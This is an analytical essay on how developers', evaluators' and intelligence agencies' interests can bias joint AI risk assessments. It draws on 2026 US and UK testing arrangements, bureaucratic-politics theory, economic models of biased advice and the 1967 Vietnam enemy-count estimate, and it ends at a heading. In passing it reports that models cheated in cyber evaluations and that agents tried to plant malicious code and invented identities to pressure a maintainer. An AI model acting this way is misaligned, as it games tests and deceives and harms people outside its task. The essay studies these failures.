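# Organizational self-interest and the reliability of joint AI safety assessments

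## Who assesses AI risk jointly, and what each party wants

In a joint assessment of AI risk, two or more organizations with their own interests work together to judge how much harm an AI system could do, or supply the evidence for that judgment. They are usually a developer, a company that builds frontier models (those at or near the limit of current capability), and an evaluator, which tests models it did not build. Military and intelligence agencies increasingly take part too. The judgment affects when a model goes on sale, who may use it and what the public hears about it, so every participant gains or loses from the result.

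An organizational interest is whatever an organization needs to keep or gain: money, staff, authority, autonomy, reputation and its main mission. These interests can affect an assessment even if nobody lies. An assessment involves dozens of small technical choices, and people who depend on a launch date or next year's budget can lean the same way in most of them without noticing.

### The encryption warnings of December 2026

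VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling the US government that their work on the mathematics behind encryption was going much faster than expected. They told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own.

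Only the companies had the models. CAISI had the mandate to test commercial AI and deal with the industry. The NSA knew how codes fail in practice and what a foreign intelligence service could do with a new attack, and much of that knowledge was secret. A company cannot tell on its own how close China is to the same result, and the NSA needs access to a model to judge it.

The administration asked the companies to pause this line of work; it is unclear whether all of them did. On December 2 the NSA publicly urged a faster move to newer encryption. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement confirming that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet, and said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the companies had consulted the government on "what to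 disclose and when". Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards or explained whether the attacks break them or only weaken them.

A reliable assessment is accurate, complete and honest about uncertainty. These qualities are worth separating because an assessment can do well on one and badly on another.

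The companies' statement may be accurate, since nothing public contradicts it, but it is incomplete. A complete assessment includes the findings that would change what a reader does, even those that embarrass the people who wrote it. The statement leaves out which standards are weak, which a bank needs to know when deciding which systems to replace first. There is a good reason to withhold these details, since they would help attackers. But the companies and the agencies also had their own reasons to withhold them, and an outsider can't tell how much each reason mattered.

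Being honest about uncertainty means matching stated confidence to the strength of the evidence. VandeHei reported that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. That is compatible with "no immediate threat", but someone who read only one description would plan rather differently from someone who read only the other.

### The main bodies

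The table is current as of late 2026. CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but "CAISI" is still the familiar name.

| Body | Who funds it | Who grants access to models | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | US government, through the Commerce Department | Developers, by voluntary agreement | CAISI |
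| UK AI Security Institute | UK government, through its science and technology department | Developers, by voluntary agreement | The institute |
| Frontier Model Forum (an industry association) | Its member developers | Each member, for its own models | The forum and its members |
| METR (a nonprofit that tests how well models work on their own) | Mainly donations | Developers, case by case | METR, within its confidentiality terms with each developer |
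| NSA testing role | US defense and intelligence budgets | Developers, under a voluntary federal framework | The government; the tests themselves are secret |

As the access column shows, the developer almost always decides whether testing happens. This is called voluntary access. In the United States it rests on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, and which was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, developers may give the government a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and one clause rules out reading the order as authority for compulsory licensing. Access is also voluntary in Britain, though eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the country's AI minister has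 declined to rule out a law.

The government may be stricter in practice than on paper. VandeHei reported that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and that the NSA's scrutiny works in some ways like "a secret regulatory regime". He named none of the models, so it is hard to know how much weight to give his report. If he is right, a developer that "volunteers" a model takes into account what happens to developers that don't.

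The rows also overlap. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It runs a taskforce with experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the NSA, and by May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The private row is about to grow, because six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised the White House that each will hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

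### What developers want

A developer wants to release on schedule, because a frontier model earns the most while rivals have nothing as good. Thirty days of government testing would therefore cost it revenue, and developers have fought over such terms. Trump called off a signing ceremony for the executive order in May, reportedly after prominent technology executives objected, and the order he signed in June was narrower, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

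Investors are a second audience. On the day of the signing, Anthropic disclosed that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing, and OpenAI was reportedly considering one, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026). A company about to sell shares has reason to dislike a finding that its product is dangerous, and about as much reason to dislike a finding that it is weak.

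Developers also care about the requirements their competitors face. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* observes that CAISI's early agreements covered Anthropic and OpenAI but left out other frontier companies. A company that already undergoes testing loses little, and may gain, if a rule requires everyone else to do the same. So a developer can sincerely support strict tests for the whole industry and resist the same tests when they apply only to itself. This is an inference from incentives, and outsiders can rarely see how much these incentives influence a particular decision.

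### What civilian evaluators want

Outside evaluators need developers to give them access to their models. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists independent verification of companies' claims and "acting as a constructive partner to frontier AI developers" among the benefits of outside evaluation. These two roles are usually compatible, since a developer can use an honest report to fix a weak safeguard (a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help). They conflict when the result is bad, the developer disputes it, and the evaluator wants to test the developer's next model.

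CAISI's mandate creates a further difficulty. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center is the industry's main point of contact in government and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks. It must also represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". If CAISI publishes a serious fault in an American model, foreign regulators can use the finding to argue for rules that CAISI has a duty to oppose.

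Government testers also want their offices to survive. Both CAISI and the UK institute sit inside government departments, and ministers can redirect them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, says CAISI had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary. Such offices have to stay useful to whoever is in charge. They also have to stay relevant, which creates an opposing pressure, because testers who never find anything alarming will struggle to justify their funding.

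Private evaluators face similar pressures. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, a critique from the time of OpenAI's o1 model, Leicht observed that many prominent testing groups share funders with policy organizations that campaign for more testing. He worried that opponents could easily portray this arrangement as self-serving, though he did not accuse the testers of bad work. He also worried that frightening results win attention from the press and from founders, while careful, nuanced ones do not.

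### What military and intelligence agencies want

Security agencies want capability, so early access to a model is valuable to them whatever its risks. A senior NSA official said in August 2026 that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. A test that shows how an attacker might misuse a model also shows the agency how it could use the model. The NSA both breaks codes and protects them, so it has reason to report a newly discovered weakness and reason to keep it secret. In the encryption case, the NSA pressed for the repair sooner than the companies had anticipated, which is some evidence that it put protection first.

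Assessors need some secrecy to do their work. The UK institute, a civilian body, wrote that modelling a risk in detail often requires highly sensitive information about paths to harm and the people who might take them. But secrecy also hides mistakes from critics. Few outsiders could check the NSA's work even if they could read the documents, since it is, by VandeHei's account, the only federal agency with the skill and staff to attack-test the best models.

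Armed services that use AI also want to apply models to their missions without limits set by the supplier. An official who sees those limits as an obstacle has a reason to find the supplier's safety concerns exaggerated.

### Interests can push the estimate up or down

Self-interest can make risk look larger or smaller. It probably leads a developer close to launch, or a commander who wants the tool now, to understate risk. But Leicht noted that alarming capability results also suit developers, since a model that might help with a cyberattack is evidently capable, and developers can choose which results to feature at launch. An agency that wants more authority over AI also benefits more from a large threat than a small one.

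Honest errors can also go in either direction. The UK institute explained that testers underestimate a model when they fail to draw out its full ability, and overestimate it when they tune their methods on the tasks they later use for scoring. So a mistaken assessment does not show that a party's interests biased it, even if the mistake benefited someone. Showing that requires identifying the choice those interests influenced.

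### Where an interest can enter

There are five such points: the choice of question, access to evidence, thresholds and counting rules, wording, and release.

Before any testing, assessors choose which risks to test for. The executive order's benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities. CAISI's mandate is wider but concentrates on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons given as examples. In 2024 the UK institute was also testing whether models can manipulate people's beliefs and whether they can act on their own in ways that limit human oversight. A model with a serious problem of either kind could still get a clean result on the American cyber benchmarks, because they don't test for it.

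Access to evidence covers what testers see and for how long. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers frequently give CAISI model versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions comes closer to measuring what the model can do, rather than what an ordinary user can get out of it with the safeguards in place. In its 2024 account, the UK institute allowed one to two weeks for a round of automated tests with reporting, another one to two weeks for a standard round with human effort, and several weeks for the deepest round, which it kept for large jumps in capability or worrying findings. Run in sequence, the first two rounds could use up nearly all of a 30-day window. Unless testers have become much faster since, that would leave no time for the deepest round on the models that most need it.

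An assessment's outcome depends on its threshold, the result at which something changes, and on its counting rules, which determine what goes into the result. Under the executive order, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" using a secret benchmark that the NSA helps develop. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both writes the standard and judges who meets it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. Publishing the threshold, however, would invite developers to aim just below it. Counting rules attract less notice but can affect the outcome just as much. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that raising the cap on the computing power an AI agent may use during a test changes its measured capability, and that models cheated in every one of the institute's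 cyber capability evaluations. Someone has to set the cap and decide whether a task counts as solved when the model cheated.

The parties bargain most directly over wording, because a joint text needs everyone's consent. The encryption statement went beyond the mathematics. Johnson reported that OpenAI and Anthropic used it to push back against proposals to restrict American companies' cryptographic research, arguing that theirs "are not the only research labs". The argument may well be sound, but it is also the companies' case for how the government should treat them, and it reached the public in a risk assessment that the White House then circulated.

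Who learns the result of an assessment depends on whether it is released. The Congressional Research Service noted that CAISI's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. The White House completed its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). CAISI had carried out more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, but in NIST's list of the center's news since 2025, the assessments of named models all concern Chinese systems such as DeepSeek and Kimi. The UK institute depends just as much on the developers' goodwill, yet it has published results on named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the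 institute also disclosed a failure in its own testing, in which agents running on the two companies' models tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer.

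## What theory predicts when interested parties assess risk together

Theories from two fields apply to joint assessments. In political science, the theory of bureaucratic politics explains government decisions as the result of bargaining among organizations with different interests. In economics, models of biased advice describe what an adviser with a stake in the answer can credibly tell someone who knows about that stake. The economic models are more precise than the political theory, but they rely on many assumptions and leave out much of the detail it captures.

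### Allison's three models

The bureaucratic theory owes most to Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who wrote about the 1962 Cuban missile crisis in a 1969 article and a book, *Essence of Decision* (1971). He explained the crisis three times, each with a different model of how governments act.

In Model I, the rational actor, a government behaves like one person who lists the options, works out what each would lead to and picks the best. An assessment is then the government's best estimate, and if it turns out wrong, the evidence or the reasoning was poor.

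In Model II, organizational process, a government is a collection of organizations that follow routines, and its leaders can choose only among the options those routines produce. *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (Krasner, 1972) recounts one of Allison's examples, in which a mistaken label led to a wrong assessment without anyone having to lie. President Kennedy's advisers wanted to know whether a small air strike could destroy the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The air force had classed the missiles as mobile, so its commander assumed they might move before the attack and would not guarantee success. Civilian experts looked again the following week and found that the missiles were not really mobile, but by then Kennedy had chosen a blockade.

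In Model III, bureaucratic politics, officials who each see a different side of an issue bargain over a decision, and the result may be one that none of them wanted. Its slogan is "where you stand depends on where you sit". In September 1962 the heads of the US intelligence agencies approved an estimate that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. Allison thought this was a defensible reading of their evidence. He also pointed out that Kennedy had declared six days earlier that no such missiles were there, and that the intelligence chiefs understood what a contrary estimate would imply. Model I and Model III can both explain the error, as they can in most cases of this kind.

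Allison was mainly explaining decisions, and assessments probably leave more room for organizational interests. A government either blockades an island or doesn't, but assessors can cover a disagreement with a vague phrase. The results of a decision also tend to show up quickly, while an estimate that a model has a small chance of helping someone build a weapon may never be clearly tested.

### What organizations protect

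Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, described the interests that organizations defend. He and Allison combined Models II and III in *Bureaucratic Politics* (1972), and he gave his own account at length in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*. His central idea is "organizational essence", the dominant group's view of the organization's main job. Officials defend that job first. They also defend their autonomy, and will sometimes accept a smaller budget in exchange for more control. They tend to neglect tasks outside the essence, though they may take one on to keep a rival from getting it.

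Applied to AI, this suggests that the hardest arguments will be over findings that threaten a developer's main business, which is building and selling more capable models. If testers find that a model gives dangerous chemistry advice, the developer can add a safeguard and carry on. The developer has far more reason to contest the method behind a finding that its next model is too dangerous to train.

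Interested officials can also decide who gets to check their work. Gelb and Halperin (1972), in *The Bureaucrat's Ten Commandments*, described how the CIA won approval for the 1961 Bay of Pigs landing, in which Cuban exiles it had trained tried to overthrow Fidel Castro. Its director, Allen Dulles, and his assistant Richard Bissell cited secrecy to persuade President Kennedy to keep out most of the experts in the State Department and the CIA, and they took their papers away with them after each meeting. When Kennedy worried about a complete failure, they assured him that this was impossible because the exiles could always retreat to the nearby mountains and fight on as guerrillas. But fewer than a third of the exiles had any guerrilla training, and an expert with a map could have spotted the almost impassable swamp between the beach and the mountains.

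### Bias without dishonesty

Gelb and Halperin thought that officials pursue their sincere beliefs about what is right along with their organizations' interests. The two are hard to separate, even for the officials themselves, so the people in that story need not be lying.

In a 2006 article on company auditors, whose clients choose and pay them, Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman drew on psychological research to argue that conflicts of interest bias professional judgment mostly without conscious dishonesty. People check an unwelcome result harder than a welcome one. They also make small accommodations, each of which seems reasonable given the last, and eventually accept what they would have refused at the start. Moore and his colleagues called this "moral seduction".

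If self-interest can bias assessors without their noticing, hiring honest people does not remove the bias. Asking assessors whether their employer's interests influenced them is not much use either, since they can sincerely say no even if those interests did. An investigator has to look at their choices, such as which results they retested and whether they settled the scoring rule before or after they saw the scores.

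### How much a biased adviser can credibly say

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most economic models of advice into two families. In one, which economists call cheap talk, an adviser can lie without penalty. In the other, the adviser can withhold information but can't lie, because others can verify what is disclosed. Joint assessments contain both kinds of communication. The statement "We judge the risk to be low" is close to cheap talk, while a test result that another body can reproduce is verifiable evidence.

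*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of cheap talk. In its simplest version, the true risk θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the adviser knows it. After hearing the adviser, the decision-maker chooses a response a, where 0 means no precautions and 1 means the strictest. The decision-maker loses (a − θ)² and so wants the response to match the risk. The adviser loses (a − θ − b)² and so wants a response of θ + b. Both sides know the adviser's bias, b, which is negative for a developer that wants weaker precautions and positive for an agency that gains from alarm.

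An adviser with b = −0.1, who wants a response 0.1 too low, can't credibly report an exact figure. If the decision-maker took figures at face value, the adviser would report a risk of 0.6 as 0.5. The decision-maker would learn to add the 0.1 back, the adviser would then report 0.4, and soon the figures would mean nothing.

Broad grades survive this problem, because a false grade moves the response further than the adviser wants. Suppose the adviser can only say that the risk is below or above some cut-off x. The decision-maker responds with the middle of whichever range the adviser names, so x/2 or (1 + x)/2. For both messages to be believable, an adviser who sees a risk of exactly x must not care which response follows. That adviser's ideal response, x − 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the two:

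x − 0.1 = (2x + 1)/4, which gives x = 0.7.

The adviser can credibly say only "below 0.7" or "above 0.7", and the responses are 0.35 and 0.85 respectively. An adviser who sees a risk of 0.75 would like a response of 0.65. Saying "below" would produce 0.35, which is further from 0.65 than 0.85 is, so the adviser truthfully says "above".

In general, the adviser can use at most N distinguishable grades, where b is the size of the bias in either direction and N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The cut-offs below are for an adviser who wants too weak a response.

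| Size of bias | Grades possible | Cut-offs | Decision-maker's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53 and 0.87 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | none | 0.083 |

The grades differ in width. For an adviser who prefers to play risk down, with a bias of 0.05, the top grade covers about an eighth of the scale and the bottom one more than half. A warning from this adviser is therefore quite precise, while reassurance conveys little information. The pattern reverses for an agency that gains from alarm, whose reassurances are more informative than its warnings.

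In this model, everyone allows for the adviser's bias, so the decision-maker is not fooled on average. But the adviser's reports lose detail, which hurts the adviser as well as the decision-maker. With a bias of 0.1, the adviser's average loss is about 0.041, compared with 0.01 if the adviser were bound to report the exact truth. So a moderately biased developer can have a selfish reason to want outside testing that makes its reports believable.

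The decision-maker would do better to let this adviser choose the response. The loss would be 0.01, compared with 0.031 from asking for advice and then deciding. Leaving the decision to the adviser is better than ignoring the adviser until the bias reaches about 0.29. This gives a government some reason to leave decisions to a well-informed industry whose bias is small. But the government would need to know how large the bias is, and with AI developers it mostly has to guess.

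### Adding a second adviser

A joint assessment has several advisers. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan model two advisers who both know the true risk and speak one after the other. If both want the response to err in the same direction, the decision-maker does no better than by listening to the less biased one alone. If they want it to err in opposite directions, the second adviser helps, because each has a reason to reveal what the other would obscure. Letting the advisers reply to each other can help further, and in some cases the decision-maker can then learn the exact risk.

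A panel's composition matters more than its size. When five developers want light regulation for the same reasons, reassurance from all five is only slightly more informative than reassurance from one. Pairing a developer with an organization that gains standing by finding faults should produce more information, even though neither is neutral.

The result about like-minded advisers holds because both already know everything. Real testers miss things, so adding more testers helps. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, used the example of the Polaris missile program, where the US Navy had several teams work separately on one key component. If each of n teams succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Three evaluators who each have a 50% chance of finding a dangerous jailbreak (a prompt that gets past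 a model's safeguards) would together find it 87.5% of the time. But this figure assumes that their misses are independent, and evaluators who use similar tools, within a time limit set by the same developer, are likely to miss the same things.

### What silence reveals

When evidence is verifiable, an adviser can mislead mainly by withholding it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 why this should fail. Suppose a developer has a test result between 0 (safe) and 1 (dangerous), can choose whether to publish it, and always wants to look safer. If outsiders assumed that a silent developer had an average result of 0.5, every developer with a result below 0.5 would publish. The silent ones would then lie between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. Those below 0.75 would then publish too, and so on, until only the worst result stayed hidden. Outsiders should therefore assume the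 worst about a party that has evidence and withholds it.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this reasoning fails when outsiders don't know whether the evidence exists. A developer that never ran the test is also silent, and usually can't prove that it has nothing to show. Developers with bad results can therefore withhold them and pass for developers that never ran the test.

In the same example, let q be the chance that a developer has no result. Developers then publish results below 1/(1 + √q) and hide the rest, which are the results the public most needs. If half of developers have no result, the worst 41% of results stay hidden. Even if only one developer in a hundred has no result, the worst 9% stay hidden.

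A public list of completed tests would be useful even without the scores, since outsiders could then draw conclusions when a test's score is not published. Secrecy rules weaken this inference, as does the possibility that a model was never tested. If officials can classify good results as readily as bad ones, even a good score may go unpublished.

### Six failure modes

Together these theories suggest six failure modes, meaning recurring ways in which interests make an assessment less reliable.

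The first prediction is *narrow scope*. Assessors examine the risks that fall within some participant's main job and leave out those that no participant gains from studying, so the assessment can be accurate but incomplete.

Parties that disagree about policy may also argue about how to count or where to draw a threshold instead. The first of Gelb and Halperin's commandments, that officials should not mention domestic politics when they discuss war and peace, helps to explain why. An official who can't give the real reason for a position needs a technical one. Technical arguments are also open to people with no authority over the policy.

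*Wording that hides disagreement* arises because the parties must all consent to the text. Each accepts a phrase that it can read its own way, so the reader sees agreement. The remedy is recorded dissent, a disagreement printed in the assessment under the name of the body that holds it. Custom discourages such dissent. In Time's *The Rules of the Game*, Gelb summed up one Washington rule as "You don't resign, you don't carry your case to the public". Vague wording doesn't prove that the parties disagreed, though, since a single biased adviser will also give only broad ratings.

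In practice, the disclosure problem takes the form of *selective release*. The parties publish the results that suit them and withhold the rest, and outsiders don't know how many results there are.

*Control through staffing and access* happens earlier, when someone decides who joins the assessment and what they may see. Dulles and Bissell used it to keep out the people most likely to object. Reorganizing the assessors can have a similar effect. Bendor and Hammond cite Warner Schilling's 1962 study of the US defense budget, in which he argued that merging the armed services into new commands would move some of their disputes inside a command, where different people would settle them on different terms, but would not end them. If an evaluator moves into the department that buys AI systems, that department can settle internally a dispute that two agencies once argued in front of the White House.

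The last failure mode is *use of the assessment in another fight*, over a budget, a contract or who is in charge. In October 1962, ten days passed between officials' decision to photograph western Cuba from the air and the flight itself. Allison attributed much of the delay to an argument between the CIA and the air force over who should fly. Both wanted the photographs, but each also wanted to control such flights in the future.

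### Objections

Krasner replied that the argument in that last example accounted for at most five of the ten days, and that an engine failure and bad weather accounted for the rest. He objected more broadly that leaders make the decisions, whatever their agencies want. A president chooses the heads of the agencies, decides whom to listen to and can dismiss people who disagree. Senior officials often take positions that differ from their agencies'. During the missile crisis the military wanted to use force, while the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, at first argued for a much more peaceful response. Krasner also thought the theory dangerous, because it lets leaders blame the bureaucracy for their own choices.

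I think this objection is strong for big decisions and weaker for assessments. Krasner himself accepted that some options never reach a president, and that agencies can set policy where presidents pay no attention. Much of the work in an assessment gets no such attention. For example, a president is unlikely to decide how much computing power an AI agent may use in a cyber test. Krasner's argument also raises the possibility, which Allison underplayed, that a slanted assessment may serve the leader's own interest. An agency head who owes the job to a president has a reason to find what the president hopes to hear.

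Bendor and Hammond admired Allison's book but found his models badly specified. Model III contains so many variables, down to the personalities of the players, that almost any outcome fits it. They called it "an analytical kitchen sink". It also includes little about hierarchy, although it is supposed to describe politics inside one. Allison also did not properly separate differences in goals from differences in beliefs. Two officials who both want to prevent a war can still disagree about whether an air strike would start one. Allison revised the book with Philip Zelikow in 1999, but Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that some of the conceptual problems remained.

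The best reply is to claim only that, for joint assessments, it is enough to name each party's interest in advance, based on its budget, authority and main job, and then check for the six failure modes. The distinction between goals and beliefs also gives a practical test. Bendor and Hammond suggest that people who share a goal will try to persuade one another with evidence and will bargain only as a last resort. If new data changes a party's position, the disagreement was probably about facts, but if the party keeps its position and changes its argument, its interest is the more likely explanation.

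They also pointed out that subordinates who know more than a president have the most influence when the president doesn't realize it. Trying to bargain openly would alert the president. This explains why interests could matter in an assessment where nobody saw any bargaining, but a theory that predicts invisible influence is hard to refute.

Edward Rhodes tested the theory directly in 1994 using the US Navy. Its officers come from rival communities of aviators, submariners and surface sailors, and the theory implies that an admiral who becomes chief will favor his own community. Rhodes compared the chiefs' backgrounds with how the navy spent its money and did not find the expected pattern. Budgets are where this kind of interest is easiest to measure, so the result is a good reason not to assume that people's positions follow from their jobs. It may apply less to assessments, because Congress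 and the defense secretary examine a navy budget closely, whereas the choices inside an assessment are mostly hidden.

### What would count against the theory in a particular case

Since a convenient mistake doesn't prove bias, an investigator has to rule out the other explanations, which should leave different traces.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Organizational interest | Errors favor the same body again and again; its arguments change while its conclusion stays; methods change after the results are in |
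| Honest error | Errors fall in both directions; people with no stake make the same mistake from the same evidence |
| Thin evidence | The parties agree about what is missing, and their views converge when it arrives |
| A leader's choice | Bodies with opposed interests support the same answer, and the answer changes when the leader does |
| Lack of capacity | Work is late or missing even where nobody gains from the gap |

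The last row is easy to overlook. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, checked whether US agencies had carried out 45 requirements in two executive orders and a law on AI. In late 2022 they could verify fewer than 40% of them, and about 88% of the agencies that probably had to publish a plan for regulating AI had not done so. Lawrence and colleagues attributed this mainly to a shortage of staff, expertise and committed leadership, along with vague instructions, though a reader of Allison might suspect that the agencies were protecting their autonomy. An evaluator may likewise skip a test because it has nobody who can run it.

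These explanations can also work together. Thin evidence leaves more to judgment, so interests can have more influence, and a leader can deliberately understaff an evaluator. But if honest error, thin evidence or a leader's preference would have produced the same choices in the assessment, the case doesn't support the theory.

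## Two disputed US intelligence estimates: Vietnam in 1967 and Iraq in 2002

US intelligence agencies have written joint assessments since the 1950s, and the records of two of the most criticized are now largely public. In 1967 the agencies agreed on a count of enemy forces in Vietnam that many CIA analysts thought far too low. In 2002 most of them agreed, wrongly, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. Both times, some participants held a view that now looks more accurate than the published one, and it is possible to trace how the agencies came to reject it.

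### How the agencies write an estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate is the most authoritative written judgment that US intelligence agencies produce together. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), senior officials, members of Congress or military commanders can request one. An officer responsible for the subject sets out the questions and oversees a draft. Specialists at each agency comment on it, and the agencies' representatives then meet to argue over the text. A representative who can't persuade the others may record the agency's dissent in a footnote. The heads of the agencies then approve the paper. The process usually takes three to six months, though during the Suez crisis of 1956 officials wrote a draft in about half an hour.

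Sherman Kent, who ran the process from 1952 to 1967, stressed that an estimate belonged to the director of central intelligence. The director then led both the CIA and the wider group of agencies. The heads of the other agencies could argue with him and dissent in footnotes, but they could not outvote him. A Special National Intelligence Estimate goes through the same steps for a narrower or more urgent question.

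### The enemy count in Vietnam

In 1967 the US command in Saigon, the Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), was fighting a war of attrition. Its staff predicted a "crossover", the point at which the enemy would lose men faster than it could replace them. Judging that prediction required knowing the size of the enemy force, but the highest estimates were about twice the lowest.

The argument was mainly about irregulars, a loose category that included guerrillas and part-time village militia. MACV had kept its count of irregulars at 112,760 for more than a year and a half, and it relied heavily on reports from South Vietnamese province chiefs. CIA analysts worked from captured documents and put the number at 250,000 to 300,000. Harold Ford, a former CIA officer, sides with the analysts in the CIA's own history of the period, *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*. He had worked for one of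 the agencies in the dispute, but he also criticizes the CIA's leaders harshly.

| Date | Source of the figure | Enemy strength in South Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| July 1966 | National Intelligence Estimate | 285,000 to 305,000 |
| December 1966 | Sam Adams, a CIA analyst | 600,000 |
| May 1967 | MACV | 292,000 |
| May 1967 | CIA, answering the State Department | About 500,000, perhaps more |
| September 1967 | Agreement in Saigon | 249,000, plus 85,000 political cadres; militia uncounted |
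| November 1967 | Special Estimate 14.3-67 | 188,000 to 208,000; militia uncounted |
| May 1968 | MACV and other military bodies | 280,000 to 330,000 |
| May 1968 | CIA | 450,000 to 600,000 |

MACV's officers told one another frankly that they worried about how the press would react to a higher estimate of enemy strength. In August 1967 General Creighton Abrams, the deputy commander, cabled Washington that including two militia categories would raise the total to between 420,000 and 431,000. The command had been giving the press a figure of about 299,000. Abrams wrote that the command had been "projecting an image of success", and he expected reporters to draw a gloomy and mistaken conclusion from the increase. He wanted the estimate to leave out the militia entirely.

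The command also had substantive reasons to leave the militia out of the count. It was a loosely organized part-time force whose units varied a great deal, and there was little hard intelligence about it. MACV thought it contributed little to the fighting. Adding hamlet guards to North Vietnamese infantry produces a large total that is little help in judging who could capture a city. CIA analysts answered that Hanoi's own commander, Vo Nguyen Giap, gave the irregulars an important role. The CIA's Saigon station added that part-time helpers did much of the work that uniformed troops did on the allied side, so comparing the two sides' totals was misleading anyway.

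The timing weakens the military's case. MACV had included roughly 113,000 irregulars in its total for years, and it proposed dropping the militia only when new evidence pushed that figure up. It then announced that enemy strength had fallen from 285,000 to 242,000, which made a change in counting method look like a result of the fighting.

### How the CIA gave way

The dispute was already delaying other work. *SNIE 14.3-1-67* (1967), a related CIA estimate, says in a footnote that figures for guerrillas, militia and cadres would have to wait for the main paper. Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, told the two sides to agree, and in September he sent his special assistant for Vietnam, George Carver, to Saigon with a team that included Adams.

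On September 10 Carver cabled Helms that MACV was stonewalling, "obviously under orders", and that its commander, General William Westmoreland, had in effect forbidden any total above 300,000. The next day MACV's intelligence chief told Carver that the command's figures were its final offer. Robert Komer, who ran the civilian side of the war effort under Westmoreland, objected that counting the irregulars would give a politically unacceptable total of more than 400,000. By September 14 Carver had accepted a total of 249,000 with no number for the militia.

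Participants disagree about why the CIA conceded. Adams and Komer said that Helms had ordered the concession by cable. Carver denied it. Helms, asked in 1992, did not remember sending such an order, but said that he had wanted an agreed figure and had not cared what it was. He was then in a harder fight with the military and the White House over the CIA's finding that bombing North Vietnam was not seriously hampering the enemy's war effort, and he didn't want a second one. He also needed to keep his access to the president. So the CIA's interests helped produce the low count, even though its analysts were arguing for a high one. The bureaucratic politics model predicts this kind of trade, in which an organization concedes on one question to protect its position on another.

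The agencies published the result on November 13 as the CIA's *Capabilities of the Vietnamese Communists for Fighting in South Vietnam* (1967). The conclusions at the front put the enemy at 118,000 regular troops and 70,000 to 90,000 guerrillas, almost 100,000 fewer than in the 1966 estimate. Deep in the discussion section, the drafters conceded that the enemy's whole military and political organization was considerably larger. MACV got the number it wanted, and the CIA could later point to the caveat, but few busy readers would have connected that caveat with the figures at the front.

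Helms could have sent President Johnson a split estimate. Other participants were using footnotes to record dissent. In an October 21 version of the CIA paper, the Air Force's intelligence representative disagreed with a sentence in a passage on North Vietnamese manpower. But Helms had committed the CIA to a position, and the head of its estimates office told Adams that there had been no choice, since the paper was ultimately Helms's. An analyst in Adams's position cannot add a dissenting footnote of his own.

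### What Tet did to the dispute

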